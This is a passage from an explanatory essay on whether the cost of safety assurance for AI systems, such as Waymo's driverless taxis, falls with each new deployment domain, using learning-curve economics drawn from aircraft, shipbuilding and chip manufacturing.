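# Does the cost of safety assurance fall as AI is deployed to new domains?

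## What does safety assurance for a new domain consist of?

Safety assurance is the work of producing and reviewing evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Makers of aircraft, railways and medical devices have long had to do it, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) into cars, machines and clinical software now do it too. The evidence always concerns a particular domain, meaning a setting of use with its own conditions and hazards, such as a city, a road type, an aircraft model, a hospital or a task. When a company moves a working system to another domain, it has to show again that the system is safe enough there. Only some of the earlier work carries over, and how much does determines whether assurance gets cheaper with each new domain, costs about the same every time, or gets more expensive.

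### From Phoenix to San Francisco

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, opened its driverless taxi service in the Phoenix area of Arizona. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports that by September 2020 its cars had driven themselves 20 million miles on public roads, 74,000 of them without a human driver. For San Francisco, Waymo kept the evaluation methods it had developed in Arizona but repeated the evaluation. It ran computer simulations and closed-course tests, then drove more than 2.7 million autonomous miles in the city during 2021 with trained specialists ready to take over (Waymo, 2022). That mileage probably overstates how much testing a second city needs, because Waymo was also introducing a new generation of its driving system on a different car model, and it used the same miles to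 train the software as well as check it.

Waymo's process begins with hazard analysis, a search for circumstances that could lead to harm. In San Francisco, these include fog, strong gusts, sand blowing off Ocean Beach, and streets where a car must squeeze between a double-parked truck and oncoming traffic. Waymo then collects local data. People first drive the cars manually, then the system drives under supervision, and finally it drives without a supervisor. The early drives produce the street maps and recordings of local traffic that later tests depend on.

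Testing has to cover the operational design domain, the stated conditions (place, road type, weather, speed) the maker designed the vehicle for. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo's engineers identify and build a set of concrete traffic scenarios for a given operational design domain, then run the candidate software through each one in simulation. They also compare predicted crash rates with those of human drivers, which requires a human benchmark that suits the place. Webb, Smith and colleagues concede that crash data can rarely be divided neatly by the conditions of the intended domain.

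The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given domain. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether a release is ready, which range from cybersecurity to behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo applies them to a particular combination of vehicle set-up, operational design domain, locations and fleet size.

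In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles then reviews a description of the safety case and may consult third-party experts, under rules the state adopted in April 2026. Most manufacturers must also drive 50,000 autonomous miles with a test driver before they may test without one, and another 50,000 before deployment, according to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The new rules don't change the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi operators, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). After launch, the company's staff keep monitoring for hazards that nobody predicted, and they can suspend all or part of the service.

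### Shared cost and local cost

Shared cost is the cost of assurance work whose results, such as tools, methods and evidence about components, can be reused in later domains. Local cost is the cost of work that has to be done again in each domain. Nearly every activity in the Waymo case involves both.

| Activity | Shared cost | Local cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The method; faults of sensors, brakes and computers | Weather, road layout, local driving habits |
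| Data and maps | Recording and labelling tools | The maps; recordings of local traffic |
| Testing | Simulator, test track, component tests | Local scenarios, supervised miles, the human benchmark |
| Safety case | Structure of the argument; evidence about company processes | Claims about the place; proof that older evidence applies |
| Outside review | Reviewers' knowledge of the system | Review of whatever is new |
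| Permits | A permit that covers a whole state | Applications in each new jurisdiction |
| Monitoring | Reporting systems, on-call engineers | New local hazards; work with local emergency services |

Evidence transfer means counting safety evidence gathered in one domain towards a safety claim in another, and each successful transfer reduces what is left in the local column. California, for example, requires heavy trucks to complete 500,000 test miles at each stage. According to *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, in the trade magazine CCJ, manufacturers may count up to 400,000 miles from other jurisdictions if they drove them in a comparable operational design domain and can supply equivalent safety data, such as crash reports. Transfer also takes work, because someone has to establish that the two domains are comparable. Waymo faces the same task when it reuses its own data.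 Favarò and colleagues accept data from earlier deployments only where the older configurations are still relevant to the new one.

Local assurance work also continues after launch. Each new software release needs its own readiness decision, and Waymo phases in each release by location and sets how many miles the fleet may drive in each location. A company operating in twenty cities therefore has more recurring work than one operating in two, unless it can qualify a release for all twenty with little extra effort.

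### Cost per domain, cost per mile and total spending

Suppose a company spends 100 units on shared tools and methods, and 10 units on local work in every city. The first city costs it 110. Over ten cities its spending averages 20 per city, which looks like a dramatic improvement, yet every city after the first has cost exactly 10. In symbols, if S is the shared cost and c₁, c₂ and so on are the local costs of successive domains, total spending after n domains is

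S + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

and the cost of adding the latest domain is cₙ, plus any new shared work that the domain makes necessary. The question of whether assurance gets cheaper is a question about cₙ.

Cost per mile or per user is total spending divided by volume, so it falls as volume grows even when each validation costs the same. Waymo's driverless mileage grew from 74,000 in September 2020 to 170.7 million by the end of 2025, according to Waymo's public safety data. If a fixed assurance bill were spread over those miles, the cost per mile would fall about 2,300-fold, even if validating a city became no cheaper. Total spending can also rise while cₙ falls, because the company enters more places. An investor may care most about the cost per mile, and a regulator with reviewers to hire may care about the total, but neither figure measures the cost of the next domain.

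### What falling, constant and rising costs would look like

Assurance costs can be compared between domains only at a fixed safety standard, meaning the same tolerated risk shown with the same confidence. Otherwise, a company could lower the cost for its fifth city by accepting weaker evidence, and a regulator could raise it for the sixth by asking for more. The choice of standard greatly affects how much evidence is needed. In *Assurance of AI Systems*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) put the American rate of fatal road accidents at a little over 10 per billion miles, so a car ten times safer would have about one. They think the public will insist on cars 100 or even 1,000 times safer. An assessor who relied on miles alone would need roughly ten times as many miles for each tenfold tightening of the standard.

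"The same standard" can mean the same crash rate everywhere or the same margin over local human drivers, which allows more crashes in a city where people drive badly. Waymo tailors its benchmarks to each place and fixes its targets before each evaluation, which guards against lowering them after seeing the results. But Favarò and colleagues publish no target figures, so outsiders cannot confirm that a later city met the same standard as an earlier one.

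With the standard fixed, costs could do one of three things.

- They could fall. Each new domain would then take fewer staff hours than the last. Economists call the relation between unit cost and cumulative experience a learning curve, usually model it as a power law, and call the percentage fall with each doubling of experience the learning rate.
- They could stay constant. Hours per domain would be flat after the first, although the average would still drift down as the shared cost spread over more domains.
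- They could rise. Later domains would take more hours, perhaps because a company begins with easy places and leaves snow and dense traffic for later, or because reviewers discover new things to ask about.

Real data rarely separate these cleanly, because companies choose the order of their domains. A company will appear to learn faster than it does if it picks a string of similar cities, and to learn nothing if it moves steadily towards harder ones. Direct cost figures are also rare, so researchers have to use proxies such as months to launch, test miles, fees or person-years. Some of these can fall without an equal fall in cost. A launch takes fewer months when a company hires more people, and road miles fall when it moves work into simulation, which also costs money.

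Waymo reported in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) that the local peculiarities for which it must refine its software "are becoming fewer with every city". In *Safe to Deploy* (2025), it explained that each geography brings new uncertainty and that it applies the same rigorous analysis before entering any new area. Both can be true, because engineers still have to look for peculiarities even when there are fewer to fix, and a search costs money even if it finds nothing. If checking makes up most of the cost of assurance, that cost could level off well above zero even while the software needs almost no local changes.

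### Why learned behaviour is harder to assure

Assurance relies on verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether the system does what its real use requires. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) breaks the traditional process for something like an autopilot into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must achieve in it, analyse the hazards, write safety requirements and validate those requirements against the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, build it, verify it against the specification, and assemble the argument in an assurance case, a more general form of safety case.

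Bloomfield and Rushby trace every failure they count in modern aircraft accidents to requirements validation, and often to a mistaken understanding of the environment or hazards behind it. They attribute no such accident to failed verification. This makes cheap expansion less likely, because the steps where assurance has failed depend on the place of use, so their cost is largely local. Reflecting this dependence, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and looks at software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane.

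Machine learning makes verification hard as well. Conventional software has a written specification, and an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that meets it. A learned component gets its behaviour from training examples, which are the nearest thing it has to a specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that such a specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of camera image and laser scan. Engineers have to assume that an input between two training examples will produce a response between the two correct ones, and some learning methods make that assumption hard to satisfy. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from its examples, as one image classifier did when it told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background.

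That weakness matters most when a system is deployed in a new setting. Distribution shift is a difference between the data or conditions a model was built and tested on and those present when it is used. The National Academies describe a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients, where formerly rare cases become common and errors increase. Developers can add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs, but its error rate depends on whether the unfamiliar inputs in the tests resemble those that appear in use, and nobody can check that before deployment.

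Without a full specification, verification has to rely on testing, which is weak evidence by itself. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 report, if a system runs for some number of hours without failure and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run as long again without failure is only about even. Supporting the failure rate that aviation demands, about one in a billion hours, would take around 115,000 years of testing alone. Aircraft makers don't need to test for that long because they understand their designs almost completely. An assessor who is already 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults can take a failure-free run as support for a further run about ten times as long. This may not apply to systems built on machine learning, since nobody understands their inner workings well enough to justify the initial confidence. The same safe mileage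 would then provide less assurance, and a company would need more of it wherever conditions change.

Some of the loss is recoverable. Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards, simpler components that check the learned part and override it when it leaves safe bounds. A conventionally engineered guard could serve in many domains, which would spread its cost across them. A car's guard, though, must perceive the road, which currently requires machine learning. General-purpose models are harder still to assure, because their developers do not know where customers will use them. Whoever builds each application then has to work out its environment, hazards and safety requirements.

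### Why forecasters care

The cost of assurance also bears on a dispute about how fast AI will spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety already strongly limits the speed of adoption wherever errors have grave consequences. They had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. They think a major reason is that testers cannot anticipate all the conditions a complex model will meet. They contrast driverless cars with AlphaZero, which taught itself chess within hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took over two decades because safety limited how far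 developers could scale up each round.

The argument is strongest if each hospital or city costs as much to validate as the one before, because better models alone will not lift the limit in that case. The limit will loosen as deployments accumulate if the cost falls steeply.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor do, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI is adopted, and that the two had looked only at the most cautious. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely bypassing their institutions. It also denied that learning has a fixed speed limit. It argued that since teenagers learn to drive in a few months, driverless cars have been slow to develop because they use data inefficiently, which developers can improve.

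The figure for doctors is weak evidence about assurance, because it shows people using AI without assurance, which avoids the cost and leaves open whether it has fallen. The teenage driver is a better point, but learning quickly is different from demonstrating safety quickly. A short road test is enough for a teenager, but Webb, Smith and colleagues consider it too low a bar for an automated system because it covers only basic skills in normal traffic. In their AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the reply mostly failed to address their argument. They restated their position that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so a better design cannot remove them. Local tests, outside review and permits are such limits, though they could still take less time if reviewers learn to trust evidence from earlier domains.

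## How do learning curves work?

People and factories usually get quicker at jobs they repeat. In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, reported that the cost of building an airplane fell by roughly 20% each time a plant's cumulative output of that model doubled. Economists now call this Wright's law, the experience curve or the learning curve. Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright avoided the term "learning curve", and that the idea had played a part in military purchasing for at least a decade before him.

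Wright studied only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, not improvements from new designs, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out. This matters when applying his curve to safety assurance, because successive airplanes off a production line are nearly identical, while each new city a driverless taxi company enters differs from the last in ways its engineers have to discover.

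### The arithmetic

If C(1) is the cost of the first unit, the cost of the nth unit is

C(n) = C(1) n^(−b)

where b is a positive number that sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever n was to begin with, so

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

For a rate of 20%, 2^(−b) equals 0.8, so b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64, the eighth 51, the sixteenth 41, the thirty-second 33 and the sixty-fourth 26. These points form a straight line with slope −b on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and analysts usually estimate b by fitting such a line to past costs.

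Cost falls by the same percentage with each doubling of output, but each doubling takes more units than the last. The first takes one extra unit and the sixth takes 32. To halve the cost of the 64th unit, the factory would have to build about 550 units in total. This matters for assurance because there are few domains compared with airplanes. A company that stops at ten cities doubles its output a little over three times, and its tenth city costs 48% as much as its first.

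Wright's original version described the average cost of all units built so far. A later study of wartime aircraft production applied the same formula to the cost of each individual unit. The two are easy to confuse, which would be a serious mistake for assurance. In the earlier example of a company with a shared cost of 100 and a local cost of 10 per city, the average cost per city is 110 after one city, 60 after two, 35 after four and 22.5 after eight. These drops look like learning rates of 45%, 42% and 36%, but the company has learned nothing and is only spreading the shared cost over more cities. From here on, C(n) means the cost of the nth unit alone.

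### Why repetition lowers costs

Practice is the obvious explanation for learning curves, and some production records show its effect clearly. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, collected American military production data from the Second World War, including Ford's records for the M-20 armoured car. Ford started making it in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut output sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per car kept falling more or less throughout. If they had depended on monthly output, they should have risen when production dropped.

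Better equipment can produce the same pattern. The hours needed to build Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the war, fell steeply, and later research with better data on the shipyards' machinery found that added equipment accounted for most of the improvement. Economists had long credited practice. Standardisation helps too, because people can only practise a job that stays the same. Boeing had settled the design of its B-17 bomber by the time 134 of an eventual 6,981 had been built, and later changes were small.

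Companies also redesign products and processes, and experience can make that more worthwhile. At one large chemicals producer, costs fell most closely in line with experience for products that had their own research projects on how to make them. A firm that expects to make a lot of a product has more reason to pay for such research.

The effect of scale on cost is harder to determine. Larger plants can spread fixed costs and buy inputs more cheaply. These savings depend on current output, whereas savings from practice depend on everything made so far. In the wartime data, monthly output had hardly any effect on cost after accounting for accumulated experience and the passage of time. A comparison of rival cost laws found stronger support for scale effects in peacetime.

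All of these have counterparts in assurance. Staff who have written one safety case will probably write the second faster. A better simulator can replace some track tests, and a company that uses the same car everywhere can reuse evidence about its brakes. Larger companies can keep a specialist team busy full time. But a company can make some of these savings before it enters another domain. With enough money, it could buy the better simulator while it still operates in only one city.

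### How much learning rates vary

The 20% figure has become a rule of thumb, but it is a poor one. *Learning Curves in Manufacturing* (Argote and Epple, 1990) reports that some organisations show remarkable productivity gains with experience while others show little or none. It attributes the variation to forgetting, staff turnover, economies of scale and how much knowledge comes in from other products and organisations. Learning rates differ even between plants that make the same product. In wartime shipbuilding, the rate at which costs fell varied more between yards than between types of ship within a yard, which suggests that management matters a good deal.

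*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey et al., 2017) estimates b for 51 products, including chemicals, electronics, energy technologies and beer. These estimates convert to learning rates of about 5% for wind turbines, 15% for beer, 23% for solar panels and 45% for transistors. The median is about 34%, and only 13 of the 51 products fall between 15% and 25%. The highest estimates are somewhat suspect. Milk's is 83%, largely because the researchers had to guess each product's total output before the records began, and that correction is very large for products whose output grows slowly.

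The researchers think the 20% figure in the early studies almost certainly came from a biased sample, and they warn that their own sample is biased too. They took their data from published experience curves and kept only products with significant improvement, so products that never got cheaper are largely missing. Applying the average rate to safety assurance would therefore assume that assurance gets cheaper, which is the point in question.

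### Forecasting with a learning curve

A curve that fits past costs well may still predict future costs badly. To test how well such curves predict, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, assembled cost and production records for 62 technologies, each covering 10 to 39 years. They fitted six laws to the data available up to a past date, then compared each law's forecasts with what happened next. In Wright's law, cost depends on cumulative production. In their version of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of production. In Goddard's law, cost depends only on current annual output. The other three were Wright's law with a one-year delay and two combinations of these laws.

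Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did only somewhat worse over short periods, so the researchers concluded that economies of scale matter alongside learning. They dropped the combination of Wright's and Moore's laws because it fitted past data well but produced large, erratic forecast errors. This suggests it had too many adjustable parameters for the amount of data. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

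The errors also grew as the forecasts extended further into the future. Nagy and colleagues applied Moore's law to data ending in 2009 and forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range is four times the bottom for 2020 and more than 27 times the bottom for 2030.

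Lafond and colleagues worked out why the range widens so fast. If experience grows at a steady rate and the yearly shocks to cost are independent of each other, the variance of the forecast error is

σ² (τ + τ²/m)

Here σ² is the variance of the random yearly shocks to the logarithm of cost, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to fit the curve. The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate over time. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, which has a larger effect on the forecast each year. Six years of data give five yearly changes, so the variance is 30σ² ten years ahead and 100σ² twenty years ahead. With forty yearly changes, the ten-year variance would be 12.5σ². Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, had already found for 53 technologies that a simpler model, based on time alone, could be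 used to predict the size of its own forecast errors.

Measured this way, experience curves forecast costs reasonably well for products with decades of records. But a company that has validated its system in four cities has only three changes in cost, from each city to the next, with which to estimate a curve.

Forecasters of young technologies face much the same shortage. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) recommends estimating b repeatedly on resampled data to give the learning assumption a confidence interval. It also splits a plant's cost into detailed accounts instead of fitting one curve to the total. Resampling captures only uncertainty about b, and the curve itself may have the wrong form. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), which concerns machines that make hydrogen by splitting water, stresses this second kind of uncertainty. The standard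 model uses deployment as a stand-in for every mechanism that lowers costs, but a forecaster still has to decide which components get cheaper with experience, whether learning happens locally or worldwide, and whether experience with one variant of a technology lowers the cost of others. A forecaster of assurance costs would have to make the same decisions about cities, hospitals or aircraft models.

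### Does experience cause the fall?

Experience and time usually increase together, so it is hard to tell which lowers the cost. In the solar panel data, the logarithm of price fell by 0.121 a year while the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.38, the same value that Lafond and colleagues estimated for the exponent b. Any two steady exponential trends will produce a neat learning curve, even if they are unrelated.

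Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, made this an argument against the learning curves that economists had been building into energy and climate models. His simple model allows both causes to operate. With K a constant and Z cumulative production, cost at time t is

C = K Z^(−b) e^(−at)

so that b measures true learning and a is the yearly decline that would happen anyway. Buyers also respond to price. Each 1% fall in price raises sales by ε%, and sales grow at a rate d for unrelated reasons. If production grows exponentially, an analyst who leaves out time and fits an ordinary learning curve will not recover b. The analyst's estimate will be

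(a + bd) / (aε + d)

Suppose that experience has no effect on costs (b = 0), costs fall by 5% a year for outside reasons, demand grows by 10% a year, and ε is 1. The estimate of b is then 0.05 divided by 0.15, or one third, which corresponds to a learning rate of 21%. This is very close to the classic rate, even though the true learning rate is zero.

Falling assurance costs can also be wrongly credited to experience. Computing gets cheaper, suppliers sell better simulators and standards bodies publish clearer guidance, all of which would benefit a company even if it had entered no new cities. Cheaper approvals could also lead a company to enter more cities. In both cases, its costs would fall as it entered more cities, even if its work in the earlier cities hadn't made the later ones cheaper.

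Wartime production provides the best evidence for separating the effects of experience and time. Battlefield needs, rather than price, drove demand, and output rose quickly and then levelled off or dropped, so experience and time moved together less closely than usual. Lafond and colleagues estimated the two effects side by side using three sets of wartime data: labour productivity for 152 series covering aircraft, ships and vehicles; early and late unit costs for 523 military products; and ten indices of contract prices.

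| Data | Learning rate after allowing for time | Share of the cost fall due to time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 54% |

The researchers conclude that experience does lower costs, and that experience and time contribute roughly equally. The result is strongest for labour hours, where experience alone had given the familiar 20%. It is weakest for contract prices. The researchers excluded one category whose prices had risen, and the effect of experience disappeared once they let each remaining category follow its own time trend. Wartime factories also made mostly fixed designs, which limits how far the finding applies to products that keep changing.

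Nordhaus's objection therefore still partly holds. Experience lowers costs, but a learning curve that ignores time will probably exaggerate by how much. Small differences in the learning rate add up over many domains. If assurance costs 100 in the first domain, it costs 41 in the 64th at the rate found for labour hours and 80 at the rate found for unit costs. The unit-cost rate is arguably the better guide, since assurance costs include test vehicles, computing and fees as well as labour.

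### A curve for safety assurance

Nobody appears to have published a learning curve for the cost of testing, certification or compliance. The published curves concern products and some services, and their costs are mostly those of making the thing. Applying them to assurance is therefore an analogy, and it needs at least one change. An ordinary learning curve heads towards zero, while some assurance work has to be done in every domain however experienced the company is. A simple way to allow for this is

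C(n) = S n^(−b) + L

L is the local cost of each domain, and S is the shared cost of the first domain. In the earlier example, the company paid the shared cost only once. Here the shared cost falls gradually, which is more realistic because engineers have to adapt their tools, methods and old evidence to each new domain and presumably get better at it.

The cost of later domains depends heavily on how the first domain's cost divides between the shared part, S, and the part that stays constant, L. Suppose the first domain costs 100 and S falls by 20% with each doubling of the number of domains. If S starts at 90 and L is 10, the 64th domain costs about 34. If S starts at 50 and L is 50, the 64th domain costs about 63, and the cost can never fall below 50. The total for all 64 domains is about 2,800 in the first case and about 4,400 in the second.

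These splits are invented, because nobody has published measurements of S and L for a real system. Waymo reports that each new city needs fewer refinements to its software. This is some evidence that the shared part shrinks, but we can infer little from it about the size of L.

The first few bills aren't enough to estimate the split, as the table below shows. In its last column, the split is still even, but the shared part falls by 36% per doubling instead of 20%.

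| Domain | S = 90, L = 10, 20% rate | S = 50, L = 50, 20% rate | S = 50, L = 50, 36% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 82 | 90 | 82 |
| 3rd | 73 | 85 | 75 |
| 4th | 68 | 82 | 70 |
| 8th | 56 | 76 | 63 |
| 16th | 47 | 70 | 58 |
| 64th | 34 | 63 | 53 |

Over the first four domains, the bills of a company with a low cost floor and ordinary learning differ by at most 3 from those of a company with a high floor and fast learning. By the 64th domain they differ by about 20, and only the company with the low floor still has much left to save.

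Even if everyone knew that the rate was 20%, ordinary variation between places could hide the split. With S at 90, the second city should cost 82. If it is 10% harder than the first, it will cost about 90, the same as a city of normal difficulty would cost under an even split. If a company deliberately starts with easy cities, these errors will consistently make its floor look higher than it is.

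More elaborate statistics would not fix the estimate. The formula has three unknowns, S, L and b, and Lafond and colleagues caution that fitting more than one to short records often makes forecasts worse. Over many domains, a floor gradually flattens the line on the logarithmic graph. With the even split, cost falls by 10% from the first domain to the second but by only 5% from the 32nd to the 64th. Few organisations will ever have enough domains to see this. It would be more practical to record hours on shared and local work separately from the start, much as the fusion standard keeps separate accounts for the parts of a plant. An analyst could then measure L directly and check whether it is constant.

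### What counts as experience?

For an airplane factory, n is the number of airplanes. Nagy and colleagues included a technology in their database only if its unit kept the same function throughout the record. Assurance has no obvious unit. n could be the number of domains a company has entered, miles its vehicles have driven or software releases it has approved, and the choice changes the learning rate.

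Suppose the cost of validating a new city halves while a company goes from one city to eight and from its first software release to its fiftieth. Suppose also that its driverless mileage grows about 2,300-fold over the same period, as Waymo's did between September 2020 and the end of 2025. If experience is counted in cities, it doubles three times, and the learning rate is 21%. If it is counted in releases, it doubles between five and six times, and the rate is about 12%. If it is counted in miles, it doubles about eleven times, and the rate is 6%. Because the same history gives all three rates, a learning rate is hard to interpret without its unit.

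The two curves also lead to different forecasts. If the company stays in its eight cities until its total mileage has quadrupled, the mileage curve predicts a cost of 44 for the ninth city, compared with 50 for the eighth. The curve based on cities predicts 48, because under that curve the extra driving does not reduce the cost of entering a new city.

The best unit of experience depends on the work involved. Miles driven provide evidence about rare events and the driving system's general behaviour. Staff practise hazard analysis and negotiations with local officials mainly when they enter a new domain, and they practise approving software with every release. A careful model might use a different unit for each kind of work, but this would add still more unknowns. The number of domains is the most natural unit for forecasting the cost of the next one, and counting only domains of similar difficulty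 is fairer than counting all of them.

Learning-curve estimates also depend on whose experience is counted. The wartime researchers tested whether total military production lowered the cost of individual products and found no consistent effect, which is a reason for caution about adding up a whole industry's experience. Outside review may be an exception, because a state official who has read safety cases from five companies has gained experience that none of those companies would include in its own count.

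## When does experience fail to lower costs?

Learning curves are based on the assumptions that a company keeps everything it has learned and that each unit resembles the last. These assumptions have failed for aircraft makers, chip makers and reactor builders, and some saw costs rise for years while output grew. None of the studies of these cases measured the cost of safety assurance separately, but most of the causes have a counterpart in validating an AI system for a new city or hospital.

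### Forgetting

Lockheed built 250 of its L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) uses the company's count of direct labour hours for nearly every plane. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours per plane then rose to another peak around the 181st, which Lockheed finished in March 1980. An ordinary learning curve fits the full record badly, although it fits the first 112 planes well, with a learning rate of 30%.

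Lockheed's output had swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. Benkard's explanation is that the company lost experience whenever production slowed, because workers left and those who stayed changed jobs. Under the union contract, senior workers could move into vacant posts and displace junior colleagues during layoffs, so a single opening could put as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. Benkard therefore replaced the running total of planes with a stock of experience that shrinks every month. For a single version of the plane,

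E(t) = 0.96 E(t−1) + q(t−1)

where E(t) is experience in month t and q is the number of planes finished in a month. At that rate, 61% of the experience held at the start of a year survives to the end. If output is steady, the stock stops growing at 25 months' worth of production, since each month's loss then equals each month's gain. Costs stop falling at the same point.

If a driverless taxi company lost its assurance experience equally fast and opened one city a year, it would never enter a new city with more than about 1.6 cities' worth of experience, however many it had already opened. At four cities a year, the limit would be nearly eight cities' worth. The pace of expansion would matter more than the total number of cities, and a company that paused for two years would restart with much higher costs.

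Lockheed's estimated rate of forgetting may be too pessimistic. *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* (Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, 2012) argues that researchers have overstated forgetting and that simpler explanations work at least as well. Two of the three had been economists at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) explains that they modelled the cost of that company's MD-80 airliner using records of strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft, whose owners sometimes demanded parts from unfinished planes. The model tracked the MD-80's costs closely. When they applied the same approach to Lockheed's L-1011, forgetting played a much smaller role in its costs, although they had to use a proxy for Lockheed's parts shortages because they had no data on them. Benkard had also tested whether a 1977 strike explained the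 rise in costs and found no effect.

The evidence from other industries is also mixed. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used archival records to re-examine wartime shipyards, which had been a prominent example of forgetting, and found a rate far below previous estimates and possibly zero. But *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) tracked 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania weekly for a year and a half and found that knowledge gained through practice faded rapidly.

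Benkard notes that the industries with documented forgetting are labour-intensive, depend on what individual workers have learned and have high staff turnover. Part of assurance fits that description. An engineer who has run hazard analyses in five cities takes her judgement with her when she leaves, although the simulator and the written safety case remain. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* is probably the closest study to assurance work. It examined 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer and found that forgetting affected the gains from them. This suggests that even deliberate improvements to a checking process need upkeep.

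### Weak transfer between products

In 1978 Lockheed began building a new version of the L-1011, the -500, on the same production line. It had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different galley and cargo compartment. Benkard estimates that only about 70% of the experience with one version counted towards the other. The first -500 therefore took about 25% more labour than another plane of the older type would have. Building the two versions in equal numbers would have kept labour about 11% higher for both, because experience carried over only partly. Benkard treats 70% as an upper limit on the share of experience Lockheed could have carried over to an entirely different aircraft.

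Memory chips show a sharper break between generations. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) studied seven generations of chips between 1974 and 1992, using quarterly data on individual firms. Early in a generation, a maker might discard 90% of its chips as defective, but with practice it could cut that to under 10%. Within a generation, costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of output. But experience with one generation meaningfully lowered the cost of the next in only two cases. Newcomers did not seem to need experience with earlier generations, either. Seven firms with no record in memory chips entered around the start of the 64K generation, while five established ones left.

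These results don't hold for all chips. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found that learning between generations was "pervasive" in EPROMs, a type of memory chip. Transfer probably depends on how much of the manufacturing process stays the same. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the place where they develop it and is lost when the process moves.

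A driverless taxi company that takes the same car and software to its tenth city is like a chip maker partway through a generation. If it replaces the sensors and retrains the driving system, it may be closer to the start of a new generation, even in a city it already serves. Waymo changed both the city and the system when it entered San Francisco with a new generation of its technology. An analyst who counted only cities might conclude that a company had stopped learning when it had changed its product.

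Experience also often transfers poorly between organisations. In the pizza study, knowledge passed between stores with the same owner but not between stores with different owners, even though all 36 were franchises of the same corporation. Distance can matter even under one owner. *Franchising, Ownership, and Experience* found that Texan pizza restaurants were less likely to fail if their owner had experience nearby, but experience elsewhere did not help. Chip makers learned more readily from other firms. Irwin and Klenow found that a firm learned about a third as much from an extra chip made by a rival as from an extra chip of its own, whether the rival was domestic or foreign. Rivals together made so many chips that firms learned more from them in total than from their own production.

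Hospitals that each validate the same diagnostic software could duplicate one another's work, as the separately owned pizza stores did. They might duplicate less work if the vendor or a regulator collected and shared the results.

### Savings that come from lower quality

Sixteen American yards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships in four years, according to Thompson. The hours needed to build each ship fell, partly because the yards added equipment. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) combined production records with data on the ships' quality and concluded that the yards had also achieved part of their productivity gain "at the expense of quality". An earlier version of the paper, from 1997, concentrates on Calship, one of the largest yards, and measures quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten the crew.

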